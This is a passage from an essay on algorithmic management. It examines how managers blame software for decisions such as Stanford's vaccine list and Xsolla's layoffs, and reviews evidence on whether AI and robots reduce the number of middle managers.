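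Age may have been the bigger problem at Stanford too. Mary Leonard, chair of the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula placed most residents within the first 10,000 doses. Leaders had not realised that the way it handled age would leave almost none of them in the first 5,000, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

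The formula added points for age to points for the job, so people who saw no patients could rank ahead of people who saw dozens a day. Stanford had a reason to consider age, since older people were more likely to die if they caught the virus, but age matters only for someone who might catch it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, pointed out that any choice of weights would put some group lower down. He was right, and so the people who chose the weights were deciding who would wait.

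### Who could have noticed

Anyone who counted the names on the list by job would have found the problem. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have asked staff to enter their job, age and level of training into the tool beforehand, and that it would quickly have seen the result.

Mary Hawn, who chaired the surgery department, was "disturbed and puzzled" to find many people on Stanford's vaccination list who were not front-line doctors, and asked colleagues with a place on it to bring a resident to be vaccinated instead, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). One resident told NPR that no department chair or chief resident had taken part in the decision, as reported in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical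 Residents* (2020).

Stanford's leaders may also have noticed the error before they released the list. The chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had identified it on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list before releasing it on Thursday. Sehgal declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether leaders had known. He said the lists were meant for review but "became published and interpreted as final". The formula doesn't explain either mistake, whether managers knowingly released a flawed list or somebody published it before the review.

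The leaders probably blamed the algorithm to deflect criticism of an error, not to hide a deliberate choice, since nothing suggests that they wanted to exclude residents. They also took "complete responsibility" in a statement on the day of the protest. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies bias in medical algorithms, still objected to managers talking "as if the algorithm has a mind of its own" when they had designed it.

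Stanford then dropped the formula and let departments decide who was at greatest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine.

### A founder who stood by the ranking

In August 2021, Aleksandr Agapitov, the founder of the video game payments company Xsolla, dismissed about 150 people by email. He told them that his big data team had analysed their activity in emails, chats and documents and tagged them as "unengaged and unproductive". Game World Observer's *Xsolla fires 150 employees using big data and AI analysis* (2021) includes a translation of the email.

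Unlike Stanford's managers, Agapitov defended the tool. He said it was as unbiased as possible, and that dismissing people based on an algorithm was much better than letting "some manager" do it based on their own views. WN Hub's *Xsolla founder on mass layoffs and AI-based employee appraisal system* reports that Xsolla rated employees out of 100 on 30 characteristics, such as reading and writing articles on the internal wiki, closing task tickets and taking part in meetings. Agapitov believes that reading and writing texts is far more efficient than making presentations, so a rating that rewards wiki use reflects at least one manager's own views.

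Xsolla had stopped growing by 40% a year, and Agapitov had decided to cut the payroll by 10%, starting with the people at the bottom of the ranking. He could use the software to choose whom to dismiss first, but he had decided himself that there would be dismissals and how far up the list they would go. His letter mentioned only the employees' behaviour. So a manager can openly endorse a tool and still use it to draw attention away from his own decision.

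Supervisors had little part in this until late in the process. According to Game World Observer, a dismissed employee said that staff did not know their ratings and that only Agapitov and some executives could see several of the dashboards. The employee had assumed that the company judged him on completed tasks and his manager's assessments, and his manager may have assumed the same.

After the announcement, Agapitov said that 60 of the people on the dismissal list, about 40%, might stay following talks with their managers. The managers may have known about good work that the ranking missed, since the analysis left out time spent in programmers' coding tools. Some may also have protected people they liked.

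### Whether people accept the excuse

Stanford's explanation did not calm the protesters, one of whom shouted "Algorithms suck!" Experiments suggest the explanation might have worked better on people with less at stake.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people who delegate to a machine escape punishment. Participants in their laboratory experiment solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own performance or an agent's would count towards another player's pay. The agent was a fellow participant in one version and an algorithm in the other. Participants could later punish or reward each other. When the outcome was bad, they tended to be more lenient towards people who had delegated to the algorithm than towards people who had delegated to a person. Feier and colleagues call this result a first indication.

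Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in a setting closer to management. In the eight studies of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, people read about hiring that discriminated by gender. They were less outraged, and held the company less responsible, when an algorithm rather than a person had discriminated, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

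People can even blame software for what another person says. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung had people converse through a messaging app, with or without replies suggested by AI. When a conversation with suggested replies went badly, participants put some of the responsibility on the AI and less on the other person. Suggesting a reply is very different from firing someone, though, and the participants had not lost anything important.

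People who receive the bad news themselves may react differently. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how customers react to being accepted or rejected. They were less pleased with an acceptance from an algorithm than with one from a person, but reacted similarly to rejections from either. They could easily blame a rejection on somebody or something other than themselves, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

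Employees may also think the process is less fair. *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and another experiment with 1,654 people in a large organisation. People considered personnel decisions less fair when an algorithm had made them, because they thought it ignored circumstances a person would have considered.

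These results measure different reactions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A worker may feel less anger at her manager for a pay cut that software calculated and still think the cut was unfair. Onlookers may be easier to satisfy because they know only that an algorithm produced a bad outcome. The Stanford residents knew who had worked from home, and within days they had heard that leaders might have known about the error. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment here directly compared onlookers with affected employees.

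### Whether the excuse changes what managers do

If blaming software works even sometimes, managers might use it to do things they would otherwise avoid. The participants in *Hiding Behind Machines* did not take advantage of the lenient treatment, but others have behaved worse.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*. In the main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report, and 12% to 16% were honest when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

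Moving a dial towards profit lets a person get a machine to misreport die rolls without spelling out the lie, as they would have to in a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six". A manager who tells a scheduling program to minimise labour costs is in a similar position, because the program may then give a single parent three late shifts that the manager never chose. However, lying was obviously wrong in the die task and the machine's role was simple, whereas cutting costs is part of a manager's job. The study shows how a vague goal can make misconduct easier, but it is weaker evidence of how often real managers would use one that way.

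Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which people contributed to a common fund and risked losing money if the group gave too little. Groups succeeded more often when people let artificial agents play for them. The agents followed a plan fixed in advance, so nobody could start giving less partway through in response to others giving less.

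People were also tempted to hide behind delegates before software existed. Senior managers could always hire a strict supervisor and then express regret about the supervisor's strictness. The same paper cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose someone to donate on their behalf tended to pick whoever would donate least.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

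Blame can also move from the software to a person who had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Hohenstein and Jung applied the phrase to the reverse case in their experiment, where the AI absorbed blame for a person.

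One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots then stalled the plane. Many accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, which were real. Elish adds that the pilots had little practice at flying by hand in such conditions because of automation, and that the cockpit instruments confused them.

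A warehouse manager who must accept the software's staffing moves but still answers for late packages could end up in the same position. The human reviewers Green worried about could too, and some managers in the OECD's survey were already unsure who was accountable for a wrong decision. But Elish's evidence comes mainly from accidents, which official inquiries investigate in detail. Bad shift schedules don't get public inquiries, so it is hard to know how often supervisors take the blame for them.

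Whether people blame the software or the supervisor probably depends on who gets to explain the result. A senior manager who chose the software can describe a bad result as a technical fault, because few of the people affected saw that choice being made. But staff do see the supervisor who has to announce the result, so they may blame her. Her superiors may also blame her, because she had the right to override the software.

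The right to override the software can leave a supervisor worse off if she cannot use it in practice. Suppose scheduling software assigns four people to a shop for a Saturday and the manager thinks she needs six. Her regional manager has questioned her last five overrides, so she accepts the four. The queue then reaches the door, and the regional manager asks why she did not override. If the software had allowed no changes, he would have had to question whoever bought it instead of her.

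Senior people at Stanford had approved the formula and could have changed the list. The residents knew this, and within a day the leaders were apologising by name. The result might have been different if a junior administrator with a formal right to correct the list had sent it out.

### "The system decided"

A manager who says that the system decided may be describing any of three situations. The manager may have had no power to change the result, may have considered the recommendation and agreed with it, or may have wanted the result all along. Only records from the time can distinguish them reliably:

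| What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system decided and the manager could not change it | The manager's access rights on that day, and any requests for an exception that someone refused |
| The system advised and the manager agreed | The manager's own assessment, written before seeing the output, and a log of the files the manager opened |
| The manager decided and used the system as cover | Messages that name the person or result before the software produced any output, or repeated runs with different settings until the desired name came up |

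The first explanation can be true for an area manager who has no way to change a score, but not for the company, which bought the software, set the threshold and could raise it. For a decision like Xsolla's, the company's records should therefore also show who set the payroll target and when. If the target came before the ranking, "the data show that you are unproductive" is at best half of the reason for the decision.

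Cover is the hardest to prove, because a manager can sincerely agree with a score that happens to suit her, and may not know herself whether it persuaded her. An auditor could compare how she treats similar recommendations for different workers. Suppose she overrides 30% of the software's suggestions to cut someone's hours, but accepts all ten that concern a worker who has complained about her. If she treated that worker like everyone else, and each decision was independent, the chance of ten acceptances in a row would be about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

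This pattern is a reason to ask the manager for an explanation, but it does not prove that she was retaliating. The worker may have wanted fewer hours. Chance is another possible explanation, because in a team of 12 with ten such suggestions for each person, there is a 29% chance that at least one worker will have such a run by luck. The evidence is much stronger if the auditor starts from the worker who complained than if he searches the whole team for a suspicious pattern.

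Managers who know that auditors can read their messages may discuss unwelcome employees only in person. Logs of access rights, settings and repeated runs are harder to avoid, because the software can create them automatically. Auditors could use these logs to check whether a manager's claim that "I could not change it" was true, though not to learn what the manager wanted.

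## Whether software removes layers of middle management

Frontline supervisors spend part of each week drawing up schedules, checking who is working and reporting the results to their own managers. If software does this, each supervisor can oversee more people. A company of the same size then needs fewer supervisors, and fewer managers to oversee them. Studies of firms that adopted robots or AI give this argument some support, although the measured effects of AI are small. The large layoffs that companies have announced are weaker evidence, because companies have several other reasons to cut managers.

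### What a wider span does to the numbers

Suppose a company has 10,000 front-line workers and every manager has a span of control of six, meaning six direct reports. The workers need 1,667 supervisors, the supervisors need 278 managers, and so on up to the chief executive, for a total of about 2,000 managers. In general, N workers with a span of s at every level need about N/(s − 1) managers, the sum of the series N/s + N/s² + N/s³ + …. With a span of 12, the company needs about 909 managers, or 55% fewer.

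More than four-fifths of the managers in the first version of the company are frontline supervisors. Removing every post between them and the chief executive would eliminate only about 330 jobs and leave the chief executive to manage 1,667 supervisors directly. Large savings therefore have to come from cutting frontline supervisors.

A company can lose many managers without losing a whole layer. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that AI can lead to fewer layers under certain conditions, and that if the number of workers stays the same, each manager must then supervise more people on average. With four layers of managers, 10,000 workers require an average of ten direct reports per manager (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). With three layers, the average rises to about 21.5, more than twice as many.

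### Why cheaper information and cheaper communication differ

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) offers one explanation of what limits how many people a manager can supervise. Workers learn to handle common problems and pass unusual or difficult ones to specialised problem solvers, who in most companies are managers. The limit then depends on how often workers ask for help and how long each answer takes.

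Suppose a manager has 40 hours a week for questions. If each worker asks four questions a week and each takes two hours, the manager can support five workers. Software can change both numbers:

| | Questions per worker each week | Manager's time per question | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4 | 2 hours | 5 |
| Workers can look up more answers | 2 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Asking is quicker, and workers ask as often as before | 4 | 1 hour | 10 |
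| Asking is quicker, and workers ask much more often | 10 | 1 hour | 4 |

Easier access to information, such as a searchable database of machine faults, lets workers solve more problems themselves. They gain discretion, and their manager can supervise more people. Faster communication has a less certain effect. A manager who can answer questions by message in half the time could support twice as many workers. But when questions are so quick to ask and answer, the company has less reason to train workers to decide for themselves, so they ask more often, and the manager may even be able to supervise fewer people.

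*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference between the two technologies with nurses and ambassadors. Nurses with better information can now treat patients who once had to see a doctor. Ambassadors used to decide matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, but now they mostly take instructions from home.

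Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They matched telephone interviews with plant managers in 2006 to records of each firm's software. Plant managers had more say over investment, hiring and new products in firms with enterprise resource planning systems, which combine data on orders, stock and finance. They had less say in firms with intranets. Where firms used computer-aided design and manufacturing, production workers had more autonomy and plant managers had wider spans of control.

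For the first two technologies, the researchers also tried to rule out coincidence. For example, they used a firm's distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the software company SAP is based, because closer firms were more likely to adopt planning systems. They had no similar method for computer-aided design, so their finding about spans is only a correlation. It is also tiny, as they estimate that a 60% increase in the use of this software would go with a span just 0.4% wider.

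Management software often makes it easier both to find information and to communicate. For example, a chatbot can answer a worker's question, and a dashboard can show headquarters every shift. Amazon's planners wanted to enforce the company's warehouse staffing software over area managers' objections. Like an intranet, that software moves decisions up the hierarchy. A company can therefore let its supervisors decide less and still need just as many supervisors.

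Some of a manager's work may also be hard to hand over to software. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), another theoretical paper, assumes that AI can reduce the routine part of supervision but not the decisions that still need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If those decisions take 5% of a manager's time for each subordinate, no manager can supervise more than 20 people, and 10,000 workers will still need about 526 managers. That limit could rise as AI becomes able to make more of these decisions.

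### Firms that bought robots or invested in AI

The largest measured drop in managers comes from a study of robots. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), later published as *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021), used Canadian customs records to identify firms that had imported robots and compared them with other firms. The data on managers come from a survey of nearly 4,000 workplaces between 2001 and 2006, when the number of managers fell by 47% at workplaces with robots and by 5% at the others. Firms with robots took on more staff overall, and their remaining managers supervised more people.

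Dixon attributes the result to managers having less to check, because robots repeat a task precisely and don't slack off. Scheduling software leaves the workers in place and takes over some of their manager's tasks, so the result for robots may not apply to it.

Firms that invested more in robots gave greater priority to product quality, but no greater priority to reducing labour costs. This suggests that they did not buy robots to save on wages, and makes it less likely that they had planned to cut managers before buying the robots. However, firms chose whether to buy robots, and Dixon's best method for accounting for that choice covers total employment, not the number of managers.

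Managers also lost decision rights to ordinary employees, who gained authority over training, and to owners and head offices, which gained authority over the choice of production technology.

In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied AI directly. They used résumés to measure the share of employees with AI skills at each of a sample of American public companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Van Reenen (2022), who discussed the paper at a conference, gives the sample as 1,218 firms.

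When the share of AI workers increased by one standard deviation, the share of junior employees rose by 1.6%, while the shares of middle and senior managers fell by 0.8% and 0.7%. These figures are probably percentage points, because the gains and losses almost cancel out. In a workforce of 10,000, that would mean about 80 fewer middle managers. Firms that already had few managers were not noticeably more likely to invest in AI, which gives some reason to think the investment came first.

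A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer managers, because the firms that invested in AI also grew. If a firm with 10,000 employees grows by 10% while middle managers fall from 20% to 19.2% of its workforce, the number of middle managers rises from 2,000 to 2,112.

Later data show a similar pattern. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* cites research by Ewens and Giroud, who found that American public companies had fewer management layers after they adopted AI. They inferred the layers of more than 3,100 firms from job moves in online résumés, since people who change jobs within a company are more likely to move up than down. The average firm had ten layers by this measure, and hierarchies in general became flatter between 2016 and 2023. A company that adopted AI in those years might have lost a layer anyway, so isolating AI's effect requires a comparison with companies that did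 not adopt it.

### Programmers who needed less help

If AI lets people solve more problems alone, they should need less coordination. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) summarises a study by Hoffmann and colleagues that found this among programmers. The study followed 187,489 developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, from July 2022 to July 2024. GitHub, the site where they shared their code, gave free access to its AI assistant, Copilot, to those with the highest-ranked projects. The study compared developers just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should otherwise have been very similar.

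Free access raised coding's share of developers' activity by 5.4 percentage points. Project management, which included helping other developers with problems and discussing long-term goals, fell from about 40% to 30%. If every activity took equally long, project management would drop from 16 to 12 hours of a 40-hour week. Developers with access also worked with fewer people, as Garicano's theory predicts when answers become easier to find.

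The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests that generative AI could flatten hierarchies. That is plausible, but open-source developers do not have to do some of the work that company managers do, such as approving leave or dealing with a colleague who keeps arriving late. Coding tools have become far more capable since 2024, so the effect could be larger now. Even then, a company would have to decide how to use the time its managers saved, for example by giving each of them a bigger team or letting them go back to writing code.

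### Platforms that left managers out

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms have gone furthest in doing without supervisors. Vertesi and Enriquez, in *The Ghost of Middle Management*, call this "automation by omission". The platform leaves out middle managers, software does part of their job imperfectly, and workers do much of the rest without pay. Vertesi and Enriquez trace the arrangement partly to ordinary companies that had already cut middle managers.

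A courier who finds a restaurant closed may have no supervisor to call, so she has to work out what to do herself or ask other couriers. If 1,000 couriers each spend 15 minutes a day on problems like this, they do 250 hours of unpaid work a day, about as much as 31 people on eight-hour shifts, and none of it would appear on the platform's payroll.

A company can operate without supervisors even if its software cannot do their job, as long as somebody else does the work or the company accepts the results. Platforms still employ managers, such as those Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed, but a courier who finds a restaurant closed would probably never speak to one.

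Ordinary companies can also shift supervisory work onto staff. If a shop removes a supervisor, the schedule may look as complete as before, but staff who are ill may now have to spend their own evenings ringing round for a replacement.

### What companies said about their cuts

In September 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the company's divisions to raise the ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He complained of extra layers, slow decisions and too many meetings.

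In the earlier example with a span of six, the company has 10,000 workers and 2,000 managers, a ratio of five to one. Raising that ratio by 15%, to 5.75, would leave about 1,739 managers for the same number of workers. But the company could reach the same ratio by turning about 220 managers into individual contributors, without dismissing anyone or installing any software, so a ratio target is poor evidence that managers' work has disappeared.

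On 28 October 2025, Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts, roughly 4% of its white-collar workforce. The figure covers corporate jobs in general, although *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025) describes all 14,000 as middle managers. Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, wrote that the cuts were meant to "reduce bureaucracy" and "remove organizational layers" while the company invested more in generative AI. Earlier that year, chief executive Andy Jassy had told employees that, because of AI, "We'll need fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today".

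Together, these statements suggest that AI had replaced the people who lost their jobs. But two days after the announcement, Jassy told investors that the cuts were not really driven by money or, for the time being, by AI. He attributed them to the company's culture, saying that years of fast growth had left it with too many people and layers. This explanation fits the 2024 target better than replacement by AI does.

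AI may also have contributed to the cuts because a company that spends heavily on it has to find the money somewhere. Cutting managers would help pay for the software, whether or not it could do their work.

In January 2026, Amazon announced about 16,000 more job cuts, again with the aim of reducing layers and bureaucracy. In February, Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. He was much more direct than Jassy about the cause, saying that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had changed how the company could work. But Block had more than doubled its staff since 2019, so it may have been overstaffed regardless of any new software.

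A headcount and a letter from the chief executive are not enough to show whether Dorsey is right about AI. Better evidence would be a record of how many hours managers spent on each task before the cuts, and who or what did those tasks afterwards. If the remaining staff did them, the company reorganised the work without automating it.

Employers seldom blamed AI for layoffs in 2025. Roytburg cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts. The firm counted 946,000 cuts in the United States in roughly the first nine months of the year. Employers attributed just over 17,000 of them to AI and another 20,000 to automation and "technological updates", together about 4% of the total.

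These figures cover all jobs, not just managers', and they depend on what employers choose to say. Executives may attribute cuts to AI rather than admit to investors that they hired too many people, or they may avoid mentioning AI for fear of alarming the remaining staff. Some cuts also have an obvious cause unrelated to software. In the same week as Amazon's announcement, the film and television company Paramount was cutting 1,000 jobs after merging with Skydance, and merged companies rarely need both sets of managers.

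### Gartner's forecast for 2026

The research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to eliminate more than half of their middle-management posts. Roytburg describes the prediction as eliminating half of their management layers, which would be a much bigger change. In the example with 10,000 workers, doubling the span from six to 12 removes 55% of the managers but only cuts the number of layers from about five to about four.

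For the forecast to come true, one in five organisations would have to roughly double their managers' spans because of AI. Babina and colleagues measured far smaller changes, although their data end in 2018. Even Amazon might not meet the forecast's threshold. If its corporate managers had an average span of six, about 58,000 of its roughly 350,000 corporate employees would be managers. To halve that number, nearly all of the 30,000 jobs cut in the two rounds would have had to be managers' jobs.

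The forecast is about the number of organisations, though, and most organisations are much smaller than Amazon. A firm with three middle managers would meet the condition by removing two, and few outsiders would notice. To test the forecast properly, someone would need to count the middle managers in a random sample of organisations before and after, and find out what happened to their work. Until then the forecast is unproven, but it looks far too high.

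### Larger teams for the managers who stay

The managers who keep their jobs may get more subordinates than the software has freed time for. Suppose a manager with six subordinates works 40 hours a week. She spends 12 hours on schedules and reports, four hours on each person's training, problems and complaints, and four hours on everything else. If software takes over all the schedules and reports, she has time for three more subordinates. With a team larger than nine, she would have to work longer hours or spend less time on each person.

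The 12 hours she saves are enough for three more people, so she could manage nine and give each of them as much time as before. If the company gives her 12 people instead, she has 36 hours for them, and each gets three hours instead of four. The effect on the number of managers is:

| Span | Managers for 10,000 workers | Manager's time per person each week |
|---|---|---|
| 6, before the software | 2,000 | 4 hours |
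| 9, with the software | 1,250 | 4 hours |
| 12, with the software | 909 | 3 hours |

The software accounts for the first 750 posts saved. The company saves the other 341 by giving each worker less of a manager's time. Experienced staff with steady work may not mind, and some will be glad to see less of their manager. But new staff usually need more help, and call-centre agents who now get mostly difficult calls may too.

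Dixon's robot study offers some evidence that the managers who stayed had more people under them but less authority over training and technology. Employees at firms with more robots also got less notice of their working hours. This could easily have made more work for supervisors, who have to deal with staff who cannot come in at short notice, but the study did not measure managers' hours.

A company could learn more from a short survey before and after it cuts managers. It could ask managers how many people report to them and how many hours they work, and ask staff how long they wait for an answer when something goes wrong. If managers were working longer hours and staff were waiting longer after the cut, the software would not have taken over all the work of the managers who left.
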